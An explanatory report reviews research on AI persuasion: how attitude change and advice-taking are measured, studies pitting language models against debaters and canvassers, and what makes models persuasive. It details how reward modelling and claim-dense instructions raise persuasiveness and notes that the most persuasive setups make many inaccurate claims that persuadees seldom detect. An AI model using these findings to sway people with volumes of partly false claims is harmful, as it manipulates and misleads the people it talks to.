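# How Persuasive AI Is, and Whether Expert Officials Resist It

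## What does it mean to be persuaded by an AI, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion is the influence of an AI system on what a person believes, prefers or decides. Research on it now centres on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to text, such as the model behind a chatbot. Psychologists and political scientists developed much of the method over decades of measuring how people sway one another. Governments have a stake in the results because their staff work with AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person.

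An AI can sway someone in three ways. Suppose an official has to decide on a new rail line. A chatbot may argue for the line, and she may find the argument good. She may draft her briefing with a writing assistant whose suggested sentences all favour the line, and come to favour it herself. Or she may copy a forecasting tool's passenger figure into the budget without having heard any argument. Researchers treat argument, absorbed suggestions and followed recommendations separately, partly because a person could be guarded against one and open to another, and partly because the same measure does not suit all three. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, made a related distinction between human persuaders, who try to move people in a chosen direction, and human advisers, whose advice people have often asked for in the hope of judging better.

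### Argument: ratings before and after

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked adults in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with three statements on a political issue, each from 0 to 100. The participants then held a written conversation of two to ten turns with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side, and afterwards rated the same statements again. The average of the three ratings is the person's attitude score. (The literature calls the person whose attitude a persuader tries to change the persuadee.)

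The change between the first and second scores doesn't measure persuasion by itself, because people rarely give the same number twice. Someone who answered 50 without much thought may answer 55 a quarter of an hour later simply from having thought about the issue. So researchers also need a control group, whose members give both ratings but have no persuasive conversation in between. Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 62 in the group that talked to the persuasive model, and from 50 to 53 in the control group. The persuasive effect is then 12 minus 3, or 9 percentage points. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation.

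In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with a model too, but about a neutral, non-political topic. Comparing the groups removes any effect of merely chatting with a machine, but not the effect of politeness. Persuadees who work out which way the researchers expect them to move can report moving that way to be polite, while the control group has no direction to guess. When the researchers contacted persuadees again five to ten months later, some of the AI's effect remained, and they argue that mere politeness or inattention would be unlikely to last so long. That seems right, but it applies only to the part of the effect that lasted, about a seventh of the original.

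An effect of 9 points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot. It does not mean that 9 percent of people changed their minds, since a person who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees. Starting positions also limit the effect, because someone who already answers 95 can rise by only 5 points. For this reason, the researchers chose issues with middling public support for part of their 2025 study.

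### Suggestions absorbed while working

People don't discuss the issue with a writing assistant, and the finished text is poor evidence of what they think, because they accept suggested sentences to save time or because the sentences read well. Researchers therefore have to ask for their opinions separately. Studies usually assign people at random to write with an assistant that favours one side, one that favours the other, or no assistant, and then ask everyone what they believe. The measure of persuasion is the difference between the groups' average opinions.

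A variant tests for inherited bias, an error that a person learns from a biased AI and keeps making without it. The researcher takes the AI away partway through and has the person continue with the same kind of task. If the person's errors still lean the same way as the AI's, and the errors of people who never had the AI do not, the person has inherited the bias.

### Advice in the form of a number

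For numerical advice the standard tool is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person (the judge) gives an estimate, receives an estimate from another person or an algorithm, and then gives a final one. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) points to the advantage of using numbers: advice-taking becomes a matter of degree, which it cannot be when the judge picks one of several options. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

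weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates 100, hears advice of 200 and settles on 140, she has moved 40 of the 100 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.4. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. At 0.5, she weighs the advice and her own opinion equally. Most people in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice less weight than that.

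The weight measures how much the advice influenced a judge, not whether the judge was right to follow it. One of Yaniv's sample questions was when the Suez Canal opened, with a first estimate of 1905 and an adviser's estimate of 1830. A judge who then settled on 1875 would again have a weight of 0.4 (−30 divided by −75). The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight was 0.48. A judge who fully adopted the advice would have been off by 39 years, slightly more than the 36 years for a judge who ignored it.

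*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also interprets the weight as a measure of perceived precision. If the judge averages her own estimate and the advice, weighting each by how precise she believes it to be, then the weight on the advice is *w* = *r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the perceived precision of the advice divided by that of her own estimate. Rearranging gives *r* = *w* / (1 − *w*), so a weight of 0.4 means *r* is about 0.67, and she treats the advice as two-thirds as precise as her own estimate. This interpretation holds only if she averages in this way, and many people seem not to. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice experiments and found that weights cluster in three places, with some judges declining the advice (0), some adopting it (1) and some compromising. An average weight of 0.4 could therefore describe a group in which everyone moved two-fifths of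 the way towards the advice, or one in which 40% copied it and 60% ignored it, which are quite different situations for an organisation worried about bad advice.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, small changes in the final estimate produce large changes in the weight. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 101, a judge who ends on 103 has a weight of 3, and a judge who ends on 99 has a weight of −1. Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 can also occur when the advice is further from the first estimate, if a judge overshoots the advice or moves away from it. Yaniv considered the measure well defined only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, which was true in over 95 percent of his cases.

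Weight on advice also misses changes in confidence, because it measures only how far people move their estimates. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident in those estimates, even when they didn't change them. An official whose hunch an AI confirms may become surer of it and act on it sooner, but her weight on advice would be zero, or undefined if the advice matched her estimate exactly.

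### Recommendations to follow or reject

Many official decisions are binary, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. The AI's recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. The labels here come from Kahn and colleagues.

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
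| Recommendation is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

In their experiment, the researchers compared cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with members of the public. Each respondent judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. For the table, the researchers counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, because when the AI agrees with someone, they can't tell whether she followed it or kept her own view.

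Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. The paper's examples include the British Post Office, where people believed a faulty accounting system (not an AI) despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an intelligence analyst doesn't open a report because the software didn't flag it. The table can record only commission errors. To detect omission errors, an experiment has to include cases where the system should raise an alarm but doesn't.

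Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is good. It can be just as harmful. According to the West Point researchers, the Aegis combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

The table's cells are imperfect measures of automation bias and algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias relative to how reliable the algorithm is. If someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone always follows a system that is right 90 percent of the time, she will make 10 mistakes in 100 decisions instead of 30. All 10 will fall in the automation-bias cell, although with no means of checking the system she could hardly have done better. The West Point study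 avoids this problem by counting only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the recommendation against a visual guide. Rejecting correct advice is also an imperfect sign of algorithm aversion, as the study acknowledges, because the person may have been sure of her first answer. If people reject the human analyst's advice just as often, dislike of algorithms is probably not the reason.

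The rate at which people follow wrong advice depends on which cases are counted. In the public sample of that study, people followed wrong advice in 9 percent of all counted cases, which included both right and wrong recommendations. Among only the cases with wrong advice, the study's statistical model estimates the rate at about 18 percent. A low rate of these commission errors is good only if people still accept right advice, because someone who rejects all advice will never make one. The ability to tell right advice from wrong is called discrimination.

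### Officials, and the people researchers usually study

The expert officials in this report are elected leaders, civil servants, intelligence analysts and military officers. They all make or prepare decisions for a state, usually with training or long experience. Their exposure to AI differs a good deal. A minister hears arguments all day but may never see a raw recommendation from a machine, while an officer on watch may see mostly machine recommendations.

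One hypothesis is that knowledge and training protect expert officials from being persuaded by AI. An official who knows her subject can spot a false claim and has counterarguments ready. Kahn and colleagues add that the cadets study both military decision-making and AI, and have a strong incentive to learn to use AI properly because they can expect to rely on it where lives are at stake.

The opposing hypothesis is that trust and haste make officials easier for AI to persuade. The same researchers also give reasons for this view: a fast battlefield pushes officers to delegate, officers who are acutely aware of their own limits may rely too much on a machine they expect to be more accurate, and the average officer may not know enough about AI to see where it fails. Skill at the job doesn't guarantee protection, since Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found automation bias even among highly trained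 pilots. Learning more about AI might not steadily help either. Horowitz and Kahn proposed that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and only those who know a lot come close to the right level of trust.

Both hypotheses could be true. A tax official might be very hard to argue out of a position on tax but still, at the end of the workday, accept the fraud-detection software's flags without checking them.

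Most of the evidence on argument does not come from ministers or officers. Both Hackenburg teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups similar to each other, but it doesn't make them representative of officials. The participants had chosen to take part and had passed a screening task, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 study that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. Their persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the 2025 team doubted whether people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey. Some officials would surely stop after one message, though others may already keep an AI open all day.

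The stakes differ too. Yaniv's judges earned about 30 US cents for each estimate that beat the average, and a survey participant who changes her mind about housing policy doesn't have to justify the change to anyone. An official may have defended her position in public, and colleagues and lawyers may review whatever she signs. It is not obvious whether this accountability would make her check the AI's claims or make its recommendation attractive as a justification she could point to afterwards.

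Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public as a stand-in for elites. They argue that the public is often a good proxy where there is no theoretical reason to expect a difference, and that elites did not yet have decades of experience with AI that would make them decide differently. They add that fairly junior personnel, not White House staff, would identify aircraft. The argument is reasonable for that task. It is much weaker for a treasury official discussing tax with a chatbot, who may be as new to chatbots as anyone but has worked on tax for twenty years.

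## Can a language model out-argue skilled people?

Researchers know much more about how well language models argue than about how well experts resist them. Experiments usually give a model and a human persuader the same task and compare how persuasive each is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find models level with human communicators or ahead of them while others find them behind, and it traces much of the disagreement to context. One obvious difference between studies is how skilled the human persuaders are and how hard they try. Out-arguing an unmotivated survey participant is poor evidence that a model could out-argue a barrister. Since 2023, researchers have tested models against increasingly strong opponents.

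### Debates between strangers

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short written debates with 900 people in the United States. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. The platform then assigned each participant a side, regardless of their own view, and an opponent, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Each side had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude, and participants then rated their agreement again. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation), which they could use to tailor their arguments.

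GPT-4 with those facts did best. Compared with a human opponent without them, it raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side by 81.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 26.0 to 160.7 percent). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the participants would end up on the opponent's side of the scale after debating a human, the odds are 1 to 1. GPT-4 would raise them to 1.81 to 1, or 64 percent of participants. If a fifth would end up there after debating a human, GPT-4 would raise the share to 31 percent. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 81 percent of minds or moved people 81 percent further.

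Salvi and colleagues also describe GPT-4 as more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time. This is the same result in another form (1.812 divided by 2.812), and it leaves out ties, which could be common on a five-point scale. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data shifted participants 0.36 points further toward its side than human opponents did, or 9 percent of the distance from 1 to 5. The human opponents were also a weak comparison, because in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to finish more convinced of the side they had just argued.

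The study's finding about personal data, which drew much of the attention, is now weaker. The article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the six facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in that calculation. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 without the facts did not clearly beat humans either, with an estimated advantage of 21.9 percent and an interval from −16.2 to 77.3. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat human strangers, but not whether the data was the reason.

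The human opponents earned the same whether or not they persuaded anyone, and many had to defend a position they didn't hold. GPT-4 had a handicap too. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences per stage, so it wrote less than the humans did.

### Persuaders with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders for success. Of the 1,242 people they recruited through Prolific, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while the rest chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either one of the other 354 recruits or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person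 or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, against 59.9 percent for human persuaders. These rates include answers that people would have given anyway, so accuracy is the better guide. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. When Claude argued for correct answers, accuracy rose by 12.2 points, and when it argued for wrong ones, accuracy fell by 15.1. Human persuaders shifted accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. Claude thus misled people about twice as effectively as humans whom the researchers were paying to mislead them. (The researchers point out that a starting accuracy of 70 percent leaves more room to fall than to rise.)

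A repeat of the quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a less one-sided result. DeepSeek beat the earlier human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers but not when arguing for right ones, and the overall difference was not significant. The comparison is also less direct, because the humans had taken part in the first experiment and not alongside DeepSeek.

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points above the human persuaders and lost about 1 point with each further question, while they stayed level. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and on the others it was too small to be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues then looked at quiz takers who had remained at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards these people went along with Claude 60.5 percent of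 the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same drop didn't appear with human persuaders, as it should have if the analysis had only picked out stubborn or well-informed people. The analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that an official's knowledge could help her even on questions outside it, because catching the AI in one error may make her doubt what it tells her next.

The humans were paid, but they don't seem to have been eloquent. They wrote an average of 14 words per conversation, while Claude wrote 70. A fair test of skill needed people who argue well professionally, or at least in competitions.

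### Experienced debaters

Researchers had already compared models with experts on single written messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested messages on polarised American issues with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' overall and were more persuasive on some issues. But writing a single message doesn't involve answering replies, which is where one would expect a trained debater to do best.

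*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 written Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion over six turns. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, faced 20 experienced debaters. Five raters read each debate without knowing who had written what and named a winner. The model won 51.2 percent of the 500 verdicts, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The raters generally scored it higher than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

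These raters were an audience, so nobody was addressing their particular doubts. Their main job was to judge who had argued better, which a person can do without changing her own opinion, as civil servants often do when they summarise the case for and against a policy. The raters' own views did tend to move toward the side they picked as the winner, whether the model or the human had argued it. The debates therefore place a 2024 model's skill in the upper part of a group of good human debaters, but they don't measure how much it persuades someone it is talking to.

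### The contest with elite debaters and canvassers

The largest test so far is the 2026 study of expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, a persuader tried to move the persuadee toward one of ten positions on British policy, in the kind of written conversation described in the previous section. Persuadees were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

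The human opponents ranged from ordinary Prolific participants to skilled persuaders. One group had won a four-round online persuasion tournament held for the study. Another was made up of debaters who competed at world-championship level. The debaters could choose their issues and research them beforehand, held about five practice conversations each, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Other opponents were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and were paid £140 an hour.

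| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The humans did persuade people. The canvassers, for instance, moved persuadees 6.9 points more than the control conversations did, but the AI's effect was nearly twice that. Skill also mattered, since the AI's lead over elite debaters was little more than half its lead over random laypeople. No individual human persuader exceeded the AI, but the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure any one person well. A large group of debaters who regularly beat the AI would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one or two might not have.

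The AI's lead does not seem to come from the human persuaders neglecting stories and listening, the core of a canvasser's craft. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

The researchers then gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. It is hard to tell how much the coaching helped, because it was not randomly assigned. The uncoached debaters competed in the first experiment and the coached ones in the second.

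### Length, speed and the number of claims

AI messages in these conversations averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to human length and speed, to see whether this difference explained the AI's lead.

Speed was easy to control, by delaying each reply. Length was harder, because models that the researchers told to write about 51 words regularly wrote more or fewer. So they set a new target each day to correct the average so far:

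next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of conversations, its next target is (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words. This method matches only the averages, so a single message could still be longer or shorter than a debater's. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds.

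The constraint reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters. With length and speed limited, the models seem to have argued only about as well as a coached champion-level debater. They were probably still better than ordinary people, since the unconstrained AI's lead over random laypeople was about twice that reduction, though this compares results from two experiments. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The result is also of limited reassurance in practice, because an official who asks a chatbot about a policy gets the long, instant answer.

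The researchers' explanation is that the extra words contain more fact-checkable claims. They call the number of these claims a persuader makes in a conversation "claim density", and they used an automated system to extract the claims from each message and check them against the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Persuadees also rated the constrained AI lower, mainly on informational qualities. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned were each about 11.8 points lower than for the unconstrained AI, while their sense of being understood was 6.8 points lower. They found the constrained AI more human-like.

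Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. This is strong evidence that the number of claims correlates with persuasion, but weaker evidence that claims cause it, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims while keeping everything else about the messages the same. Longer messages, for example, almost inevitably contain more claims. However, the number of claims predicted the effect better than word count when the researchers put both into one analysis, which supports their explanation.

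They also don't show why more claims should persuade more. People may take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case, each point may add a little, or a longer list may simply be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. The reason would matter for officials. A specialist would probably not be impressed by the length of a list, and she would already know most of the points. But her experience would help less if the thirty-seven claims included one good argument that she had never had to answer.

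Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the variation in persuasion, less than the number of all claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Persuadees whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These persuadees had no particular training in the subject, so the result doesn't settle whether a specialist would do better.

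Liu and colleagues offered another explanation for Claude's success in their quiz. Claude used more words of extreme certainty than the humans did, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and those words were associated with compliance. This doesn't explain the AI's lead in the contest with experts, where it used fewer such words than its human opponents and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. A confident tone may be more persuasive in a trivia quiz, where people have little else to judge by.

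### Persuading people to give money

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, because people can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up. After a conversation, each of 2,888 persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers chose this charity to suit the human persuaders, canvassers whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the AI persuader and told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

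People who talked with the AI donated 21.3 pence more on average than a control group, and people who talked with one of 18 canvassers donated 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The ratio of more than three to one is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI raised both the share of people who donated and the average amount donors gave.

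The result answers the worry that persuaded participants were merely choosing a more agreeable answer, but it shows little beyond that. The money was a small windfall that participants had received minutes earlier, and canvassers who are skilled at persuading people in person had to type, without using their voice or face. The researchers say the effect may differ where the stakes are higher.

### What remained months later

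In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 persuadees from the three policy experiments rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

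By the follow-up, the AI had kept 14 percent of its effect and the humans 5 percent, although Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Its long, rapid messages may have left people little chance to think of objections, and opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend not to last. The results therefore do not support the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people for a quarter of an hour. However, the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and an effect of 1.9 points is small.

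The fading of the effect may protect public decisions less than it seems to. A minister can sign an order the same day she is persuaded, and the order remains in force after her opinion drifts back. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might also hear the same argument many times, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

### The experts were doing the persuading

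The experts in these studies were persuaders, and the people being persuaded were paid volunteers from the general public, so the results don't show that AI persuades experts. None of the experiments measured how much an elite debater or a permanent secretary would change their views after fourteen minutes with the same AI. Being good at making arguments might help a person see through them, but that is a separate ability and would need its own test.

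Other conditions also limit the results. All the conversations took place in writing, which suits a machine that produces 294 words in a second. In a meeting, a human expert can also use her voice and standing, and respond to how people react. But the researchers cite earlier experiments in which video and attentive listening added little, so the advantage of meeting in person may be small. The chat software prevented people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept out AI-written text, but it slowed down humans who could otherwise have used prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to the persuadees, whereas an adviser may have spent years earning a minister's trust. The policy questions were all British, and most persuadees had no professional stake in the issues.

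Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among persuadees who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points, less than a quarter smaller, among those who knew a lot. Knowledge may protect people from AI, but the lead would also shrink if well-informed people resisted the AI no better than others and were simply persuaded more by humans. A survey participant who knows a lot about housing is also very different from an official who drafts a housing bill.

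## What makes a model's arguments persuasive?

The contest with experts did not explain why the models were so persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to measure separately how much a model's persuasiveness depends on its size, the information it has about the person, instructions on which tactics to use, and training to persuade. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 positions on political issues.

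### Separating the possible causes

For each participant, the software randomly chose the issue, the model, its persuasion tactics, and whether it received information about the participant. The researchers could therefore compare, for example, all the conversations in which the model had this information with all those in which it didn't, and expect other differences to average out.

The effect of size was harder to isolate because commercial models also differ in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model answers after it has learned to predict text. So the researchers gave open models, which anyone can download and retrain, the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable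 relationship between size and persuasiveness. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were supposedly the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers' curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The comparison assumes that outside estimates of size are right and that OpenAI changed only the post-training.

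To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. In other conditions, they also trained models with details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. This is a more precise answer to the question the corrected GPT-4 debate study left open. But an assistant could learn much more from years of an official's emails than from a few survey answers.

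To compare tactics, the researchers wrote eight sets of instructions for the model. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, which is the study's widely quoted 27 percent gain. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

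| Change to the model | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more compute (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward modelling, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |

GPT-4.5 was also more persuasive in conversation than in writing a single message. Its 200-word message moved readers' views 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people's views 3.6 points more. About two-fifths of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

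### What reward modelling did

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. The simpler one, retraining a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, produced no detectable gain.

The other method was reward modelling. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved, and used them to train a copy of GPT-4o, called the reward model, to predict that movement from the conversation so far. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model predicted would move their opinion most. This method selects among the persuading model's drafts without training that model, so it can help only when the drafts differ. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts were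 more alike.

According to the study's abstract, training methods increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. That figure seems to describe the most favourable case, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9. The average gain was about 32 percent for the two open models and 6 percent for the commercial ones. Reward modelling therefore helped a weak model more than it helped the strongest ones. It made the small Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an organisation without a large budget could build a model that persuasive.

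The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive combinations produced about 22 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of those were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were about 6 claims per conversation and 16 percent inaccurate.

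The researchers used AI to check the claims because there were 466,769 of them. GPT-4o extracted the claims from each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers independently assessed 198 of the messages. Their average ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

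These high correlations don't measure the automated checker's error rate, because a checker that scored every message ten points lower than the humans did would still correlate perfectly with them. All 198 messages came from a single model, the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the test can't show that the checker was equally good on the newer models with the worst scores. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reuses the procedure, adds that results may depend on what is online when the check runs. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the exact percentages, since the same checker rated every condition.

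Most of those comparisons suggest a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. In the open models, reward modelling lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitation training, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points.

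A model can give more true information even when a lower percentage of its claims are accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about 16 accurate ones and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, so at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate. A specialist would have more errors to catch, and catching them might make her trust the rest less, as seemed to happen in the quiz with Claude. Someone outside her own field would hear more claims without noticing the errors.

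Models may make these false claims because they make so many claims overall. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

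### Whether facts help every model

Results from later models complicate the finding about facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the exact instruction from the Levers study. Its first experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on 12,988 participants. Its second tested Grok 4 again, along with newer versions of the other three, on 6,157 participants. In both, the models argued about only two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants.

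Averaged across models, the instruction to use information made no clear difference, but it made the GPT models less persuasive. GPT-4.1 shifted 17.1 percent of people to its side with a plain instruction to persuade and 12.7 percent with the instruction to use information. For GPT-5, the figures were 20.4 and 11.0 percent. Chen and colleagues report that the instruction helped Claude and Grok, but in the first experiment those gains were less than 1 point each and smaller than their standard errors, so they are much less well supported than the loss for GPT.

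The studies' designs differ in ways that could matter. The Levers study averaged its results over hundreds of British issues and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues mainly measured whether people supported a policy at all, so someone who went from strong to mild opposition counted as unmoved. Facts might also persuade people less on the minimum wage, where many have already heard the arguments, than on an obscure issue.

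The results do conflict if the Levers finding is meant as a rule for all models. GPT is the hardest case to explain, because GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o had gained more from the instruction than the older GPT-4o did. One clue is that GPT-5, when free to choose its tactics, often urged people to act, such as by calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals, but not in those with more sources and numbers. However, a model may simply urge action more often when the person already seems to agree. Conversations full of claims still tend to persuade, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with experts, but telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

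### Attitudes and actions

A reliable way to change attitudes might not change what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. A model tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition, on subjects such as facial recognition or child poverty, while a control group chatted about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form.

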